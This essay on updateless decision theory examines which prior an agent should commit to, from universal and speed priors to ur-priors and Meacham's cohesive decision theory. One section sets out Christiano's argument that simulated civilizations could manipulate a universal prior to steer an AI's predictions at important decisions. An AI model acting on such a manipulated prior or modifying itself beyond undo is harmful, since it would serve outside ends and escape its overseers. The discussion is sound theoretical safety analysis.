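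Forced exploration cannot help when the threat comes from a branch that the agent will never observe. Abram Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that agents need broad priors to learn, but an updateless agent with a broad prior probably won't learn, because it will keep giving weight to strange worlds that reward odd behavior in this one. A universal prior is about as broad as a prior can be, which is its main attraction for an updating agent.

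### Can a natural machine solve the problem?

One could object that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but they found no good definition of a natural one. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a definition by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter translators more likely. He hoped this process would have a stable distribution over machines, but none exists.

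Another option is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a reference machine, which somebody would have to choose. This test may also be too easy to pass. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with ε = 1/1,000 needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine. The translator in the other direction has to contain the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, but a policy like doing nothing takes very little space.

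One could also choose the machine using evidence about the world. The known laws of physics seem to fit into a fairly short program in an ordinary language such as Python, so perhaps the agent should use Python. An updating agent would then count the evidence about physics twice, first in choosing its prior and again when it updates. An updateless agent would be judging its policies from a later standpoint, with beliefs that already include some physics. That may well be an improvement, but the prior would no longer come before all evidence.

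### Could agents inside the hypotheses manipulate the prior?

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior has another weakness. Some of its short programs simulate whole universes, and agents in those universes might deliberately influence anyone who relies on the prior.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes how this might happen. People give a predictor a sequence of bits from a sensor and ask what bits will come next. They know that someone in a sealed room will think for a year and then produce those bits, so if the predictor works, they get the answer a year early. A predictor that uses Solomonoff's prior combines the predictions of every program that has reproduced the sequence so far, giving the shortest programs the most weight.

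The intended program would simulate our universe and output the readings of the right sensor. It may be fairly long, because it is hard to specify one sensor in a whole universe. A rival program might simulate a simpler universe for an enormous time, since the prior has no penalty for running time. If intelligent life develops there, the inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple and infer that their universe is a prominent hypothesis in other people's universal priors. They could then work out who uses such priors for important decisions, simulate those people, and write correct predictions in the places a program would be likely to take its output from. When an important decision arose, they would instead write whatever prediction served their own ends.

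Xu estimates that specifying such a universe could take 10 to 1,000 bytes. A version based on the Game of Life might take 16 bytes, including a starting pattern and a rule for reading the output. By comparison, the observations behind an important decision might amount to a million bytes. Xu also guesses that the inhabitants could concentrate on between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and on one decision in a thousand, which would give them an advantage of 30 to 40 bits over a program that doesn't take importance into account.

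Michael Cohen raises a serious objection in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, which is that the inhabitants cannot observe what their universe outputs. If the machine has 80 output instructions, and each might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possibilities, or about 10^38, and the inhabitants have no way to tell them apart. Cohen argues that intelligence and effort can't improve on guessing, so sensible inhabitants would not bother trying.

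Christiano replied in the comments that the program people hope for has the same difficulty. It has to pick out one obscure camera on Earth, while the inhabitants of the simpler universe can write their message in many conspicuous places at once. They therefore do not need to know the output rule, as long as their message is easier to read than the camera. Christiano added that a civilization with only a 1% chance of making the attempt would lose 7 bits. Cohen objected that this replaces sensible decisions with random choices.

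Xu answers several other objections. One is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to false predictions would seem to be longer than one that always predicts correctly. Xu replies that the switch comes from the inhabitants' own reasoning, so it doesn't make the program longer. Another objection is that simulating other civilizations would take a lot of computation, but the inhabitants could use the results on many universes. A third is that civilizations with opposite aims might cancel out, but a difference of a few bits can give one of them most of the influence.

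Christiano's reply answers the objection that the inhabitants are guessing, because they only have to beat other programs of similar length. Whether they would depends on the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, and Xu's byte counts are guesses. The argument shows that manipulation is a real possibility, but not that it would dominate the prior.

Never updating can make the problem worse, but only when branches interact. An updating agent eliminates every program that has made a false prediction, so a program's inhabitants have to predict correctly for a long time and lose their influence after a false prediction. The same limits apply to an updateless agent whose branches don't interact.

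Where branches do interact, the inhabitants can simulate the agent's decision procedure instead of making predictions. They can then bring about good or bad outcomes in their own universe depending on what the agent would do on Earth. If the agent's utility function covers their universe, those outcomes count at their full prior weight, which for Xu's 16-byte universe is about 2^(−128), even if the agent is certain that it lives somewhere else. An agent that cared only about our universe could ignore the scheme, but its designers would have to specify our universe in advance, which a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

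### Speed priors and narrower priors

Solomonoff's prior is also impossible to compute, because no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever print *x*. *Learning Universal Predictors* lists two kinds of approximation: the speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 2002, and context tree weighting.

A speed prior penalizes programs for running time as well as length. In one simple version, the weight of a program *p* is 2^(−|*p*|) divided by the number of steps it takes, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does. This makes the prior computable to any desired accuracy. For example, programs that need more than a trillion steps contribute at most a trillionth in total, so stopping at a trillion steps causes an error no larger than that.

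The penalty is large for Christiano's simulated civilizations. A universe that runs for 10^30 steps before it produces any output is penalized by about 100 bits, compared with the 128 bits it takes to specify Xu's example. But an honest simulation of our own universe from its beginning would also be heavily penalized, so the penalty favors programs that model only the sensor and its surroundings. It is an open question whether manipulative agents could still gain influence through some fast program.

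For a predictor, this bias toward shortcuts may be harmless or even useful. But an updateless agent with a speed prior would also care more about worlds that a computer could simulate faster. Suppose two worlds have programs of equal length, but one takes a million times as many steps to run. The agent would give up a benefit in the fast world only for a benefit at least a million times as large in the slow one. This seems hard to justify unless someone is running these worlds on a computer and paying for the computing time.

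Context tree weighting uses a much narrower class of hypotheses. Each one predicts the next symbol from a limited number of preceding symbols, and simpler hypotheses get more weight. It doesn't require choosing a universal machine, but someone has to decide how far back the hypotheses can look. A rule that looks back 20 symbols can't model a scheming civilization, but it can't model Omega either, so an agent whose prior contained only such rules could not represent counterfactual mugging.

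The computable alternatives have another problem. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction usually answer the complaint that the prior depends on the machine by saying that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. They answer the complaint that the prior can't be computed by pointing to computable approximations. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these answers conflict, because the approximations do not always converge. Even without this conflict, the first answer can fail for an updateless agent when branches interact.

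A designer could try to keep Omega and exclude the schemers by choosing the worlds in the prior one by one, but that takes a lot of knowledge about which worlds to include. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* expresses doubt that any class of priors is really safe for an updateless agent without near-perfect knowledge of our universe.

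## Should the agent use the beliefs it had when it was created?

Any agent that can ask which prior to use already has some beliefs, so it could use those instead of constructing a prior from programs. It would then keep the commitments it would have made at its first opportunity, with the beliefs it had then as its prior. Nobody has to choose a universal machine or a list of worlds. But the first opportunity to commit may come long after the agent's creation, and some decision problems begin before the agent exists.

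### Committing at the first opportunity

Discussions of this question often use causal decision theory (CDT), which judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which judges an action by what the agent should expect on learning that it had taken that action. "Son of CDT" and "Son of EDT" are the procedures that CDT and EDT agents would adopt if they could rewrite themselves.

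An agent can't foresee every problem it will meet, so it makes the one general commitment that Stastny describes, to act from then on in whatever way it would have wanted to commit to at that time. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a 2025 post by Wyeth, adds that an agent with limited computing power can't think through every possible commitment when it is created, so it has to work them out later and act as if it had made them at the start.

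Suppose coin A lands heads at time 1, and the agent sees it. At time 2 the agent makes its general commitment. At time 3 coin B also lands heads. Omega then proposes a counterfactual mugging on each coin, with the same stakes as before: $100 to pay and $1,000 to win. It bases its predictions on the agent as it is after time 2.

| Policy after heads | Value by the beliefs of time 0 | Value by the beliefs of time 2 |
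|---|---|---|
| Pay on both coins | $900 | $350 |
| Pay on A only | $450 | −$100 |
| Pay on B only | $450 | $450 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

An agent that decides using its time-2 beliefs pays only on B, because it is certain that paying on A would lose $100. If it used its time-0 beliefs, it would pay on both. It could still switch to those beliefs at time 2, but by then it expects that switching would lose it $100.

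Whether the agent pays depends on when it learned the result, not when the coin landed. If it had not yet seen coin A at time 2, it would have paid on A as well. Everything it learns before committing permanently rules out branches, so a delay can substantially lower its expected payoff.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example of a missed opportunity. A CDT agent can rewrite itself at time 1. At time 2 somebody copies it, at time 3 each copy can rewrite itself, and at time 4 the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. At time 1, CDT recommends becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change. If the agent misses that chance, CDT recommends against the same change at time 3 because one copy's decision no longer causes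 the other's, even though the agent's utilities haven't changed.

### Which connections count

The commitment date and the agent's beliefs still don't determine what it will do. Suppose Omega made its prediction about coin B at time 1, before the agent committed at time 2. According to Stastny, Son of CDT would refuse to pay, because the commitment can't have caused the earlier prediction. Son of EDT, even with the same beliefs about the coin, could still pay, because having made the commitment is evidence about what Omega predicted.

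Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* works through a similar case using Newcomb's problem. Omega offers the agent a closed box and a transparent box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if Omega predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. At 7 a.m., a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself, and Omega makes its prediction at 9. The rewritten agent, called Son of CDT, takes only the closed box if Omega scanned the agent at 8, but takes both boxes if Omega scanned it at 6. Omega foresees the rewriting equally well in either case, so the agent that takes both boxes finds the closed one empty.

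Arbital compares this to a rule of following the evidence on every subject except those involving Fred from accounting, and believing whatever Fred says about those. A principle of rational choice should not contain an arbitrary exception, and 7 a.m. looks like one. A defender of CDT could reply that the time is not arbitrary, because that is when the agent's decision began to have effects.

The exception can cost the agent a lot of money. In Soares and Fallenstein's retro blackmail case, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the system will pay. The system knows all this and has a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides. It would do well to rewrite itself to refuse, since the researcher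 could work out from the original code that it would do so.

A CDT agent doesn't take the chance to become an agent that refuses blackmail. It treats the researcher's prediction as depending on the old code, which its present decision can't affect. If it is sure that the blackmail is coming, it expects to lose $100 million by paying or $150 million by refusing, so it would even pay $49 million to avoid becoming a refuser. Committing at the moment of its creation would not help, because the code existed before the agent ran. Even the earliest commitment Son of CDT can make is therefore too late for some problems.

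Son of EDT can do better with old predictions, but it isn't simply an agent that maximizes expected utility under its original prior. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* shows the difference with two people, Alice and Bob, who each choose a successor to act for them. Each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. The successor can be either a machine that always keeps the dollar or an updateless EDT agent that uses its creator's prior and utilities. Neither side can observe or predict what the other does.

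Alice thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will send the updateless agent, and she is almost certain that two updateless agents would act alike. If she sent one, it would therefore pay, because it would value paying at about 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 and keeping the dollar at about $0. But Alice's choice of successor gives her no evidence about what Bob or his successor will do, so she expects a successor that pays to cost her a dollar and gain her nothing. Since she follows EDT, she sends the machine that keeps the dollar.

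Both calculations use Alice's prior, but they give different results because the updateless agent's action correlates with what Bob's successor does, while Alice's decision about whom to send does not. So keeping the commitments you would have made can differ from doing what is best according to your original beliefs. The two usually agree in counterfactual mugging, because Omega predicts what the agent will do regardless of how it came to do it. Finnveden notes that if the two successors could see each other, the updateless one would be a much better choice.

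The difference disappears if we assume that an early decision to self-modify correlates with exactly the same things as the action it leads to. That may be reasonable if the two are a minute apart. It is less plausible if a programmer designs an AI system and a much more capable version of that system acts centuries later, because the programmer's decision may correlate with those of other programmers, and the system's with those of other advanced systems.

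### An agent born into the problem

The agent in Nesov's original story had no chance to commit before the coin landed. Stastny calls such an agent "born into" the problem, and asks why someone who was not already updateless might act as an updateless agent would. He finds four possible reasons, which don't all support acting on the same beliefs.

The first argument, which underlies the "Son of" theories, is that commitments tend to benefit the agents that make them. As with coin A, it gives an agent born into the mugging no reason to pay. It also supports using the beliefs held at creation only if the agent could commit at creation. A person persuaded at forty would use the beliefs they have at forty, including everything they have learned by then. Stastny considers this version relatively unproblematic.

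An agent might instead care about what happens in the world where the coin fell the other way, perhaps because it thinks that world exists and contains a counterpart of itself. Let *c* be its present credence that such a world exists, and suppose it cares about money there as much as money here. Paying is then worth *c* × $1,000 − $100, which is positive if *c* is above 0.1. The agent can pay even if it was born into the problem, and it doesn't need an old credence about the coin, since the calculation uses its present beliefs about which worlds exist and how much it now cares about them.

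This second reason doesn't work for an orthodox CDT agent, because paying in this world doesn't cause anything to happen in the other. It also fails when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. Once the agent knows the digit, it knows there is no world in which the digit is different, and Stastny finds it nonsensical to care about what happens in an impossible world.

The third possibility is that the agent is inside Omega's simulation. Omega may have to run a copy of the agent to find out whether it would pay, and the copy would also seem to see heads. If the agent has credence *s* that it is the copy, and it wants the real agent to have the money, then paying is worth *s* × $1,000 − (1 − *s*) × $100, which is positive if *s* is above 1/11. The agent is again using its present beliefs, this time about whether it is the copy. Even a CDT agent can reason this way, since what the copy does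 causes Omega to pay.

Stastny points out several difficulties with this third reason. It conflicts with the premise that Omega is honest, because the copy has been told something false. A simulation that uses little compute might not behave as a very complex agent does. Omega could also give the copy a different goal. If the agent wants paperclips and its copy wants staplers, neither wants to help the other. The agent also needs a rule for assigning probabilities to being one observer or another, and some of these rules, combined with CDT or EDT, lead it to accept sets of bets that are sure to lose.

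The fourth reason is that the alternatives should be rejected, partly because of those losing bets. Someone might give up CDT because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, give up EDT over some other case, and then adopt the updateless rule directly. Stastny thinks this reason gets most of its force from the trouble that updating theories have with questions about which observer one is. An agent that takes this route can pay even if it was already facing the mugging when it was created, provided its prior gives tails enough weight. But the faults of other theories don't determine what that prior should be.

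So only the first reason supports using the beliefs the agent had when it was created, and only from the moment it could commit. Using an earlier prior needs a different justification, and the most natural candidates are problems in which the agent's existence is at stake.

### Before the agent existed

Abram Demski describes such a problem in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. A maker who wants flowers planted writes the code for an agent, but gives it a utility function that has nothing to do with flowers. The maker then studies the code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The question is whether it should plant them.

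Suppose the agent values a life without planting at 100, a life with planting at 90, and never existing at 0. If it evaluates its policies without knowing whether it exists, planting is worth 90 and not planting is worth 0, because the maker would not run an agent whose policy is not to plant. Once the agent knows that it exists, not planting seems to be worth 100. An agent that commits at its first opportunity after creation usually already knows that it exists, so it would commit to not planting, and a maker who reads code well never runs such an agent.

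Demski's own proposal is for the agent to select a policy after only a little computation, with the policy determining how the agent uses what it works out later. This handles the flowers example if the agent selects its policy before it can tell whether it exists, and if its utility function covers worlds in which nobody ever runs it. Some agents can't meet the first condition. An agent that begins with sense data or with axioms about itself may be able to infer that it exists before it selects a policy.

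Demski acknowledges that the method also doesn't specify how early to select the beliefs. They should have settled enough to be sensible, but the agent must not yet have the information it is supposed to ignore, and there may be no moment when both are true. A commenter on the post warned that an agent could hand control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignores too much, or miss chances to cooperate with agents in other universes if it ignores too little.

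Evolution is, in a sense, people's maker. *You're in Newcomb's Box* argues that it made us because of what we would do, much as Omega fills a box because of what somebody will choose. On that view, anyone who would take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem should take seriously the idea that they exist because they are going to have many children. The comparison is weaker than the flower case because evolution doesn't create people based on predictions of their choices. People inherit genes from ancestors who reproduced, and a person who decides against having children still had those ancestors.

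In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) describes a case with a closer connection. Under functional decision theory, a relative of updateless decision theory, an agent considers what would happen if the theory recommended each option. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended against children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore recommends having children.

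Schwarz counts this against the theory, because its followers have much worse lives in this situation than followers of CDT. A defender can answer that the comparison assumes that the man exists, while according to the theory he would probably not exist to enjoy the better life.

The man might object that he already exists and that nothing he decides now can change that. This parallels the objection to paying Omega, that the coin has already landed, and people who reject that objection have little reason to accept this one. But the man gives up a tolerable life, which is a greater loss than the mugged agent's $100.

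Cases like these lead some people to think an agent should choose its commitments from a very early standpoint. After a week of talking to updateless decision theorists, Wyeth reported that they disagree about how far back an agent should go. The strong and perhaps original view is that it should go back as far as possible, even to before its creation, in case somebody reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. Wyeth replies that the agent would then be choosing its commitments as if it knew nothing about the universe, except perhaps what pure reason can establish.

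One defense of such ignorance is that every mathematically possible universe exists, so an agent designed without knowledge of any particular one might do best across all of them. Wyeth sees no direct reason to believe in these universes and doubts that any workable agent could form preferences about them. Even if one could, Wyeth expects agents that care only about our universe to outcompete it here.

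Wyeth's reply is strongest against an agent that discards everything it knows, but the agent in the flower case only has to set aside the fact that it exists. It can keep its knowledge of physics, flowers and this maker's habits. Those facts are the same whether or not the maker runs it, so they cancel out, as the record of earlier coin tosses did.

The chance of having had a different maker doesn't cancel. Suppose a second maker's only condition for running an agent is that it would refuse to plant flowers for the first. Let *p* be the prior probability that the first maker, rather than the second, receives the agent's code. With the utilities above, a disposition to plant for the first maker has an expected utility of 90 × *p*, and a disposition to refuse has one of 100 × (1 − *p*). Planting is better only if *p* is above 10/19, or about 0.53. The agent may know who made it, but to choose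 from a standpoint before its creation, it needs a probability for makers it never had. It had no beliefs then, so someone has to supply them.

Wyeth finds it more sensible to start from the agent's creation, or shortly afterward, when it knows at least the basic facts about our universe. A new agent may know almost nothing, and Son of EDT could start rewriting itself at once based on beliefs it would soon have corrected. Wyeth calls it unsafe to give such an agent the means to modify itself unless somebody can undo the changes and restart it. The danger may be smaller if the agent has to do a lot of mathematics before it concludes that it should rewrite itself, since it would know more by then. But an agent that waits will also know that it exists, and Demski's maker, after reading its code, would leave it switched off.

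## Can a hypothetical credence before all evidence serve instead?

An agent that judges its policies from before its own creation needs probabilities that it never held, such as the chance of having had a different maker. Philosophers who study rational belief already use a credence function of this kind, called an ur-prior or a hypothetical prior. It represents the credences that would be right for somebody with no evidence. Most of these philosophers use it to explain what evidence supports, but Christopher Meacham has also described a decision theory that can use it to choose plans.

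### What ur-priors are for

David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), needed such a function to say how credence should follow chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should normally have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but not after watching it land. Lewis therefore stated the rule, now known as the Principal Principle, for a reasonable initial credence function C:

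C(A | the chance of A is *x*, and E) = *x*

Here E is any further evidence that bears on A only through A's chance. As the seminar notes *Lewis on chance* explain, an ideally rational person's credences at any time come from conditioning one of these functions on their evidence. The functions give probability zero only to what is impossible, so the person can condition them on any evidence that might turn up.

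Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* (2016) collects problems that ur-priors help with, including lost evidence. Suppose you learn that a fair coin landed heads and later forget it. If you only condition your latest credences on new evidence, your credence in heads stays at 1 forever. If you condition an ur-prior on the evidence you have now, it goes back to 0.5. Similarly, someone who once updated wrongly can start again from the ur-prior instead of building on the mistake.

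Another problem is old evidence. Astronomers had long known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. The oddity strongly supported the theory, but conditioning on something you already believe with credence 1 changes nothing. An ur-prior gives the oddity a credence below 1, so you can ask whether conditioning on it raises the ur-prior's credence in the theory.

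An ur-prior can differ from every belief state the agent has had, including its first. Meacham imagines a robot that engineers switch on with some fact already in its memory. If they then delete the fact, the robot should be able to become less sure of it. Its first credences can't show how much less sure, because they were already based on it.

Meacham distinguishes three views of what an ur-prior is. It may be the agent's first credence function, which takes us back to the beliefs the agent had when it was created. Or it may be any function that gives the agent's actual credences at every time when conditioned on the evidence the agent had then. On this functional view, which Meacham associates with earlier work by Michael Titelbaum, the function doesn't have to be found in the agent's mind. Finally, it may represent the agent's evidential standards, such as how the agent is disposed to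 respond to evidence or thinks it should respond. Titelbaum, who speaks of hypothetical priors, compares such standards to moral ones.

The functional view leaves an updateless agent without an answer in some cases. If a robot is certain of a fact throughout its existence, then for any credence above 0, some function assigns that credence to the fact and still fits the robot's whole history of belief. Meacham's concern is that these functions differ on what the fact supports. They also differ on what an updateless agent should do. If the fact is that Omega's coin landed heads, a function that starts heads at 0.5 fits the robot's history as well as one that starts it at 0.95. With the stakes used so far, the robot should pay Omega under the first function and refuse under the second.

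Evidential standards can settle the matter, because the robot may have a view about how likely heads would be without the fact. Meacham thinks this approach is the most promising, if the standards must also meet further conditions of rationality. But standards can change, for example when a scientist comes to value simplicity more, so an updateless agent that uses its own standards must still decide which date's standards to use.

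### Satan's apple and the binding debate

Meacham's decision theory came out of a dispute about agents that can't commit themselves. In 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne described a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, each offer coming twice as fast as the one before. The first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2 a unit of utility to her, the second is worth 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is thrown out of Eden and loses 10 units.

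Eve considers each piece separately. Whether she takes finitely or infinitely many of the others, taking this one too makes her a little better off and does not affect whether she has to leave. So she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory, and that Eve's trouble comes from her inability to bind herself. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the general claim the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. Binding here means having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome of some complete plan, rather than having more willpower, which would not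 help an agent that follows standard decision theory at every step.

Accepting the principle would affect other disputes. Defenders of EDT often ask followers of CDT why they aren't rich, since people who take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem usually get the million. Arntzenius replied in 2008 with a case in which EDT does worse than CDT. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether the bet will win.

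A follower of EDT always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing one costs less, and she loses an average of $7 over ten games. A follower of CDT ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of $7. But a follower of EDT who could bind herself beforehand would also choose the Yankees, so by the Binding Principle the case is not an objection to EDT. The principle would not help CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the prediction is made before the agent is born, because no later commitment could affect the prediction.

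Meacham rejects the principle. Giving Eve the power to bind herself gives her a different decision problem, and good results there don't excuse bad ones in the problem she has. Meacham compares the appeal to binding with a defense of CDT in a case where Death has predicted which of two cities a man will visit and will be waiting for him there. As soon as the man leans toward one city, CDT favors the other. Some defenders say this would not happen if he could choose at random. But he may have no coin to toss, and a coin that Death can't predict would change the situation greatly by raising his chance of survival from almost nothing to 50%.

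The Binding Principle resembles the more plausible claim that it would be unfair to blame any one decision theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding. Meacham accepts this claim but argues that it doesn't protect standard decision theory, because another theory can keep Eve in Eden without giving her any new options.

### Cohesive decision theory

That theory tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do. Let *ic* be the agent's initial credences, *iu* its initial utilities, and S a complete strategy for every decision problem it might face. The cohesive expected utility of S is

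Σ *ic*(*w* : S) · *iu*(*w*), summing over all possibilities *w*.

The expression *ic*(*w* : S) is the credence in *w* on the supposition that the agent follows S. Meacham lets followers of EDT and CDT interpret this supposition in their own ways. The agent finds a strategy with the highest total and does what that strategy prescribes for its present situation. Like an updateless agent, it still responds to what it has learned.

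This is close to the updateless rule with *ic* in place of P0, apart from Meacham's separate symbol for utilities. Unlike in the "Son of" procedures, the agent only has to work out what it would have wanted, and doesn't need to have made a commitment or even to have had a chance to make one.

Meacham considers three ways to understand *ic*. It could be the agent's first credence function, but Meacham sees no good reason to prefer an agent's first credences to, say, its last. An ur-prior is a more attractive choice. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a related possibility, the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation.

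Suppose an agent is created already knowing that Omega's coin landed heads. If *ic* is the agent's first actual credence function, it gives tails probability zero and the agent refuses to pay. If *ic* is an ur-prior that gives tails 0.5, the agent should pay under the evidential version of the theory. Whitcomb's ideal subject could pay or refuse, depending on whether being in the agent's situation includes knowing that the coin landed heads.

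In a second version of the theory, the agent uses its current utilities and may be unsure what its initial credences were:

Σ *cr*(*ic*ᵢ) Σ *ic*ᵢ(*w* : S) · *u*(*w*)

Here *cr* is the agent's current credence function, *u* its current utilities, and *ic*ᵢ one candidate for its initial credences. The inner sum is the strategy's value under each candidate, and the outer sum averages these values. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that its initial credence in heads was 0.5 or 0.95. Paying Omega is worth $450 under the first candidate and −$45 under the second, so its average value is $202.50 and the agent pays.

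A third version, which appears only in a footnote, covers more than one agent. It assumes a single correct ur-prior for everybody, and an agent that is unsure which ur-prior is correct again averages over the candidates. The agent looks for the best global strategy, which assigns a complete strategy to every possible agent, then carries out its own part. This lets agents coordinate without communicating. However, the formula uses the utilities of whichever agent is doing the calculation, so a selfish agent would choose a global strategy in which everyone else serves it.

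Some have objected to Meacham that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences, not its initial ones. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by current credences, since that is the theory under dispute. Support for a decision theory has to come from the cases it gets right.

By that standard, the apple case gives only limited support to initial credences. Eve knows the whole setup from the start and learns nothing surprising as the offers arrive. Her case is a good argument for evaluating whole plans, but it doesn't test whether to evaluate them using old beliefs. A better test is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Under the evidential form of cohesive decision theory, the agent should leave the $1,000 behind even when it can see what both boxes contain. Meacham admits that this is counterintuitive,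 and so is the theory's verdict on an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar. Under the theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

### One standpoint or many?

If an updateless agent uses an ur-prior, it matters whether there is more than one to choose from. Titelbaum states the Uniqueness Thesis in *Precise Credences* as the claim that any body of evidence permits exactly one credence distribution. If that is true, it also holds when there is no evidence, so all rational agents share one ur-prior. In MBlume's marble problem, the agent at twenty, the agent at forty and the prediction market would all derive their probabilities from that ur-prior and differ only because of their evidence or mistakes.

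Uniqueness would make updateless behavior easier to defend. An agent that pays Omega gives up money because of the odds it assigns to something that didn't happen. If other odds would have been just as reasonable and would have let it keep the money, the agent has no obvious reason to stick to its own. A permissivist, who thinks that the same evidence can rationally support different credences, can answer that preferences are also partly up to the agent, and that Dai treated the weights of possible worlds as part of the agent's preferences.

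Nobody has yet found a rule that convincingly picks out the one correct function. Solomonoff's prior is a candidate, but it depends on the choice of machine. The principle of indifference, which gives equal credence to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish, depends on how one describes the possibilities. Titelbaum illustrates this with an example from Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 meter. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is under half a meter is 1/2. If all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8, because a cube with a side of half a meter has a volume of an eighth of a cubic meter.

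Suppose Omega takes a cube from this factory. If the cube is large, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is small, Omega gives the agent a prize, provided the agent would have paid had the cube been large. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over lengths considers large and small cubes equally likely, so it pays if the prize is above $100. An agent that spreads its credence evenly over volumes considers a large cube seven times as likely as a small one, so it pays only if the prize is above $700. Even after measuring the cube, the two agents will still disagree about how large the prize must be to justify paying.

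In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) argues that rationality permits many different priors. He gives the example of his six-year-old godson, who knew only that Joe, Donald and Jo were running for president. The boy could give each a credence of 1/3, or he could divide his credence equally between Joe winning and Joe losing, which gives Joe 1/2. Pettigrew once argued that people in this position must spread their credence evenly over the most specific possibilities they can distinguish, but he now rejects that argument.

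Pettigrew's new argument treats credences as options and counts more accurate ones as better. A high credence in one candidate is very accurate if that candidate wins and very inaccurate otherwise, while equal credences across the candidates avoid the largest errors. Before any evidence, the agent has no probabilities with which to weigh these outcomes, so it has to use a rule that weighs the better and worse cases directly. He thinks people may rationally differ in how much risk of error they accept, and different attitudes lead to different priors. Even a single attitude permits a range of priors if it is at all inclined toward risk.

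Pettigrew's argument relies on his account of how to value accuracy, which a defender of uniqueness could reject. If he is right, an updateless agent may have to pick a prior from a range with no reason to prefer one, and then keep to it even if it might do worse as a result. An updating agent also has to pick, but shared evidence will often make its choice unimportant.

In some cases the disagreement makes no difference. If both branches share the information that a coin has a 50% chance of heads, every function that obeys the Principal Principle gives heads and tails equal weight. That helps with a truly random coin but not with MBlume's marble, where the uncertainty isn't about a known chance.

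Uniqueness would also be of limited use until somebody could say which credence function is the rational one, and Meacham makes a similar point about updating rules. Two agents that both believe in a single correct ur-prior can still give different credences to the candidates, and may then differ on how large the prize must be before they pay Omega.

### Working backward from present beliefs

An agent that can't write down its ur-prior directly might try to recover it by removing its evidence from its present beliefs. Since posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, it can divide:

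prior odds = present odds / likelihood ratio of the known evidence.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.9 that there is copper under a hill, so its odds are 9 to 1. Its evidence is a positive magnetic survey and a positive soil sample. The survey is positive 80% of the time when there is copper and 10% of the time when there isn't, a likelihood ratio of 8. The soil sample is positive 60% of the time with copper and 20% without, a ratio of 3. If the tests are independent given whether there is copper, their combined ratio is 24. Dividing the current odds by 24 gives prior odds of 3 to 8, or a prior credence in copper of 3/11, about 0.27.

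The agent now digs and finds copper. Omega asks for $100 and explains that if there had been no copper, it would have given a prize to any agent that would pay after finding copper. As with the marble, whether the agent should pay depends on whether the two branches share the test results. If they do, the results cancel, the odds of no copper to copper are 1 to 9, and the agent should pay only for a prize above $900. If Omega would instead have imagined whatever results a hill with copper might have produced, the odds are 8 to 3, and the agent should pay for any prize above $37.50.

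The agent can do this only if it remembers its credence from before it dug. Once it has seen the copper, its odds and the likelihood ratio of what it saw are both infinite, so dividing one by the other gives no answer. It also has to know how its pieces of evidence are related. If the soil sample only repeated what the survey had already shown, the combined likelihood ratio is 8 instead of 24, and the prior credence in copper is about 0.53.

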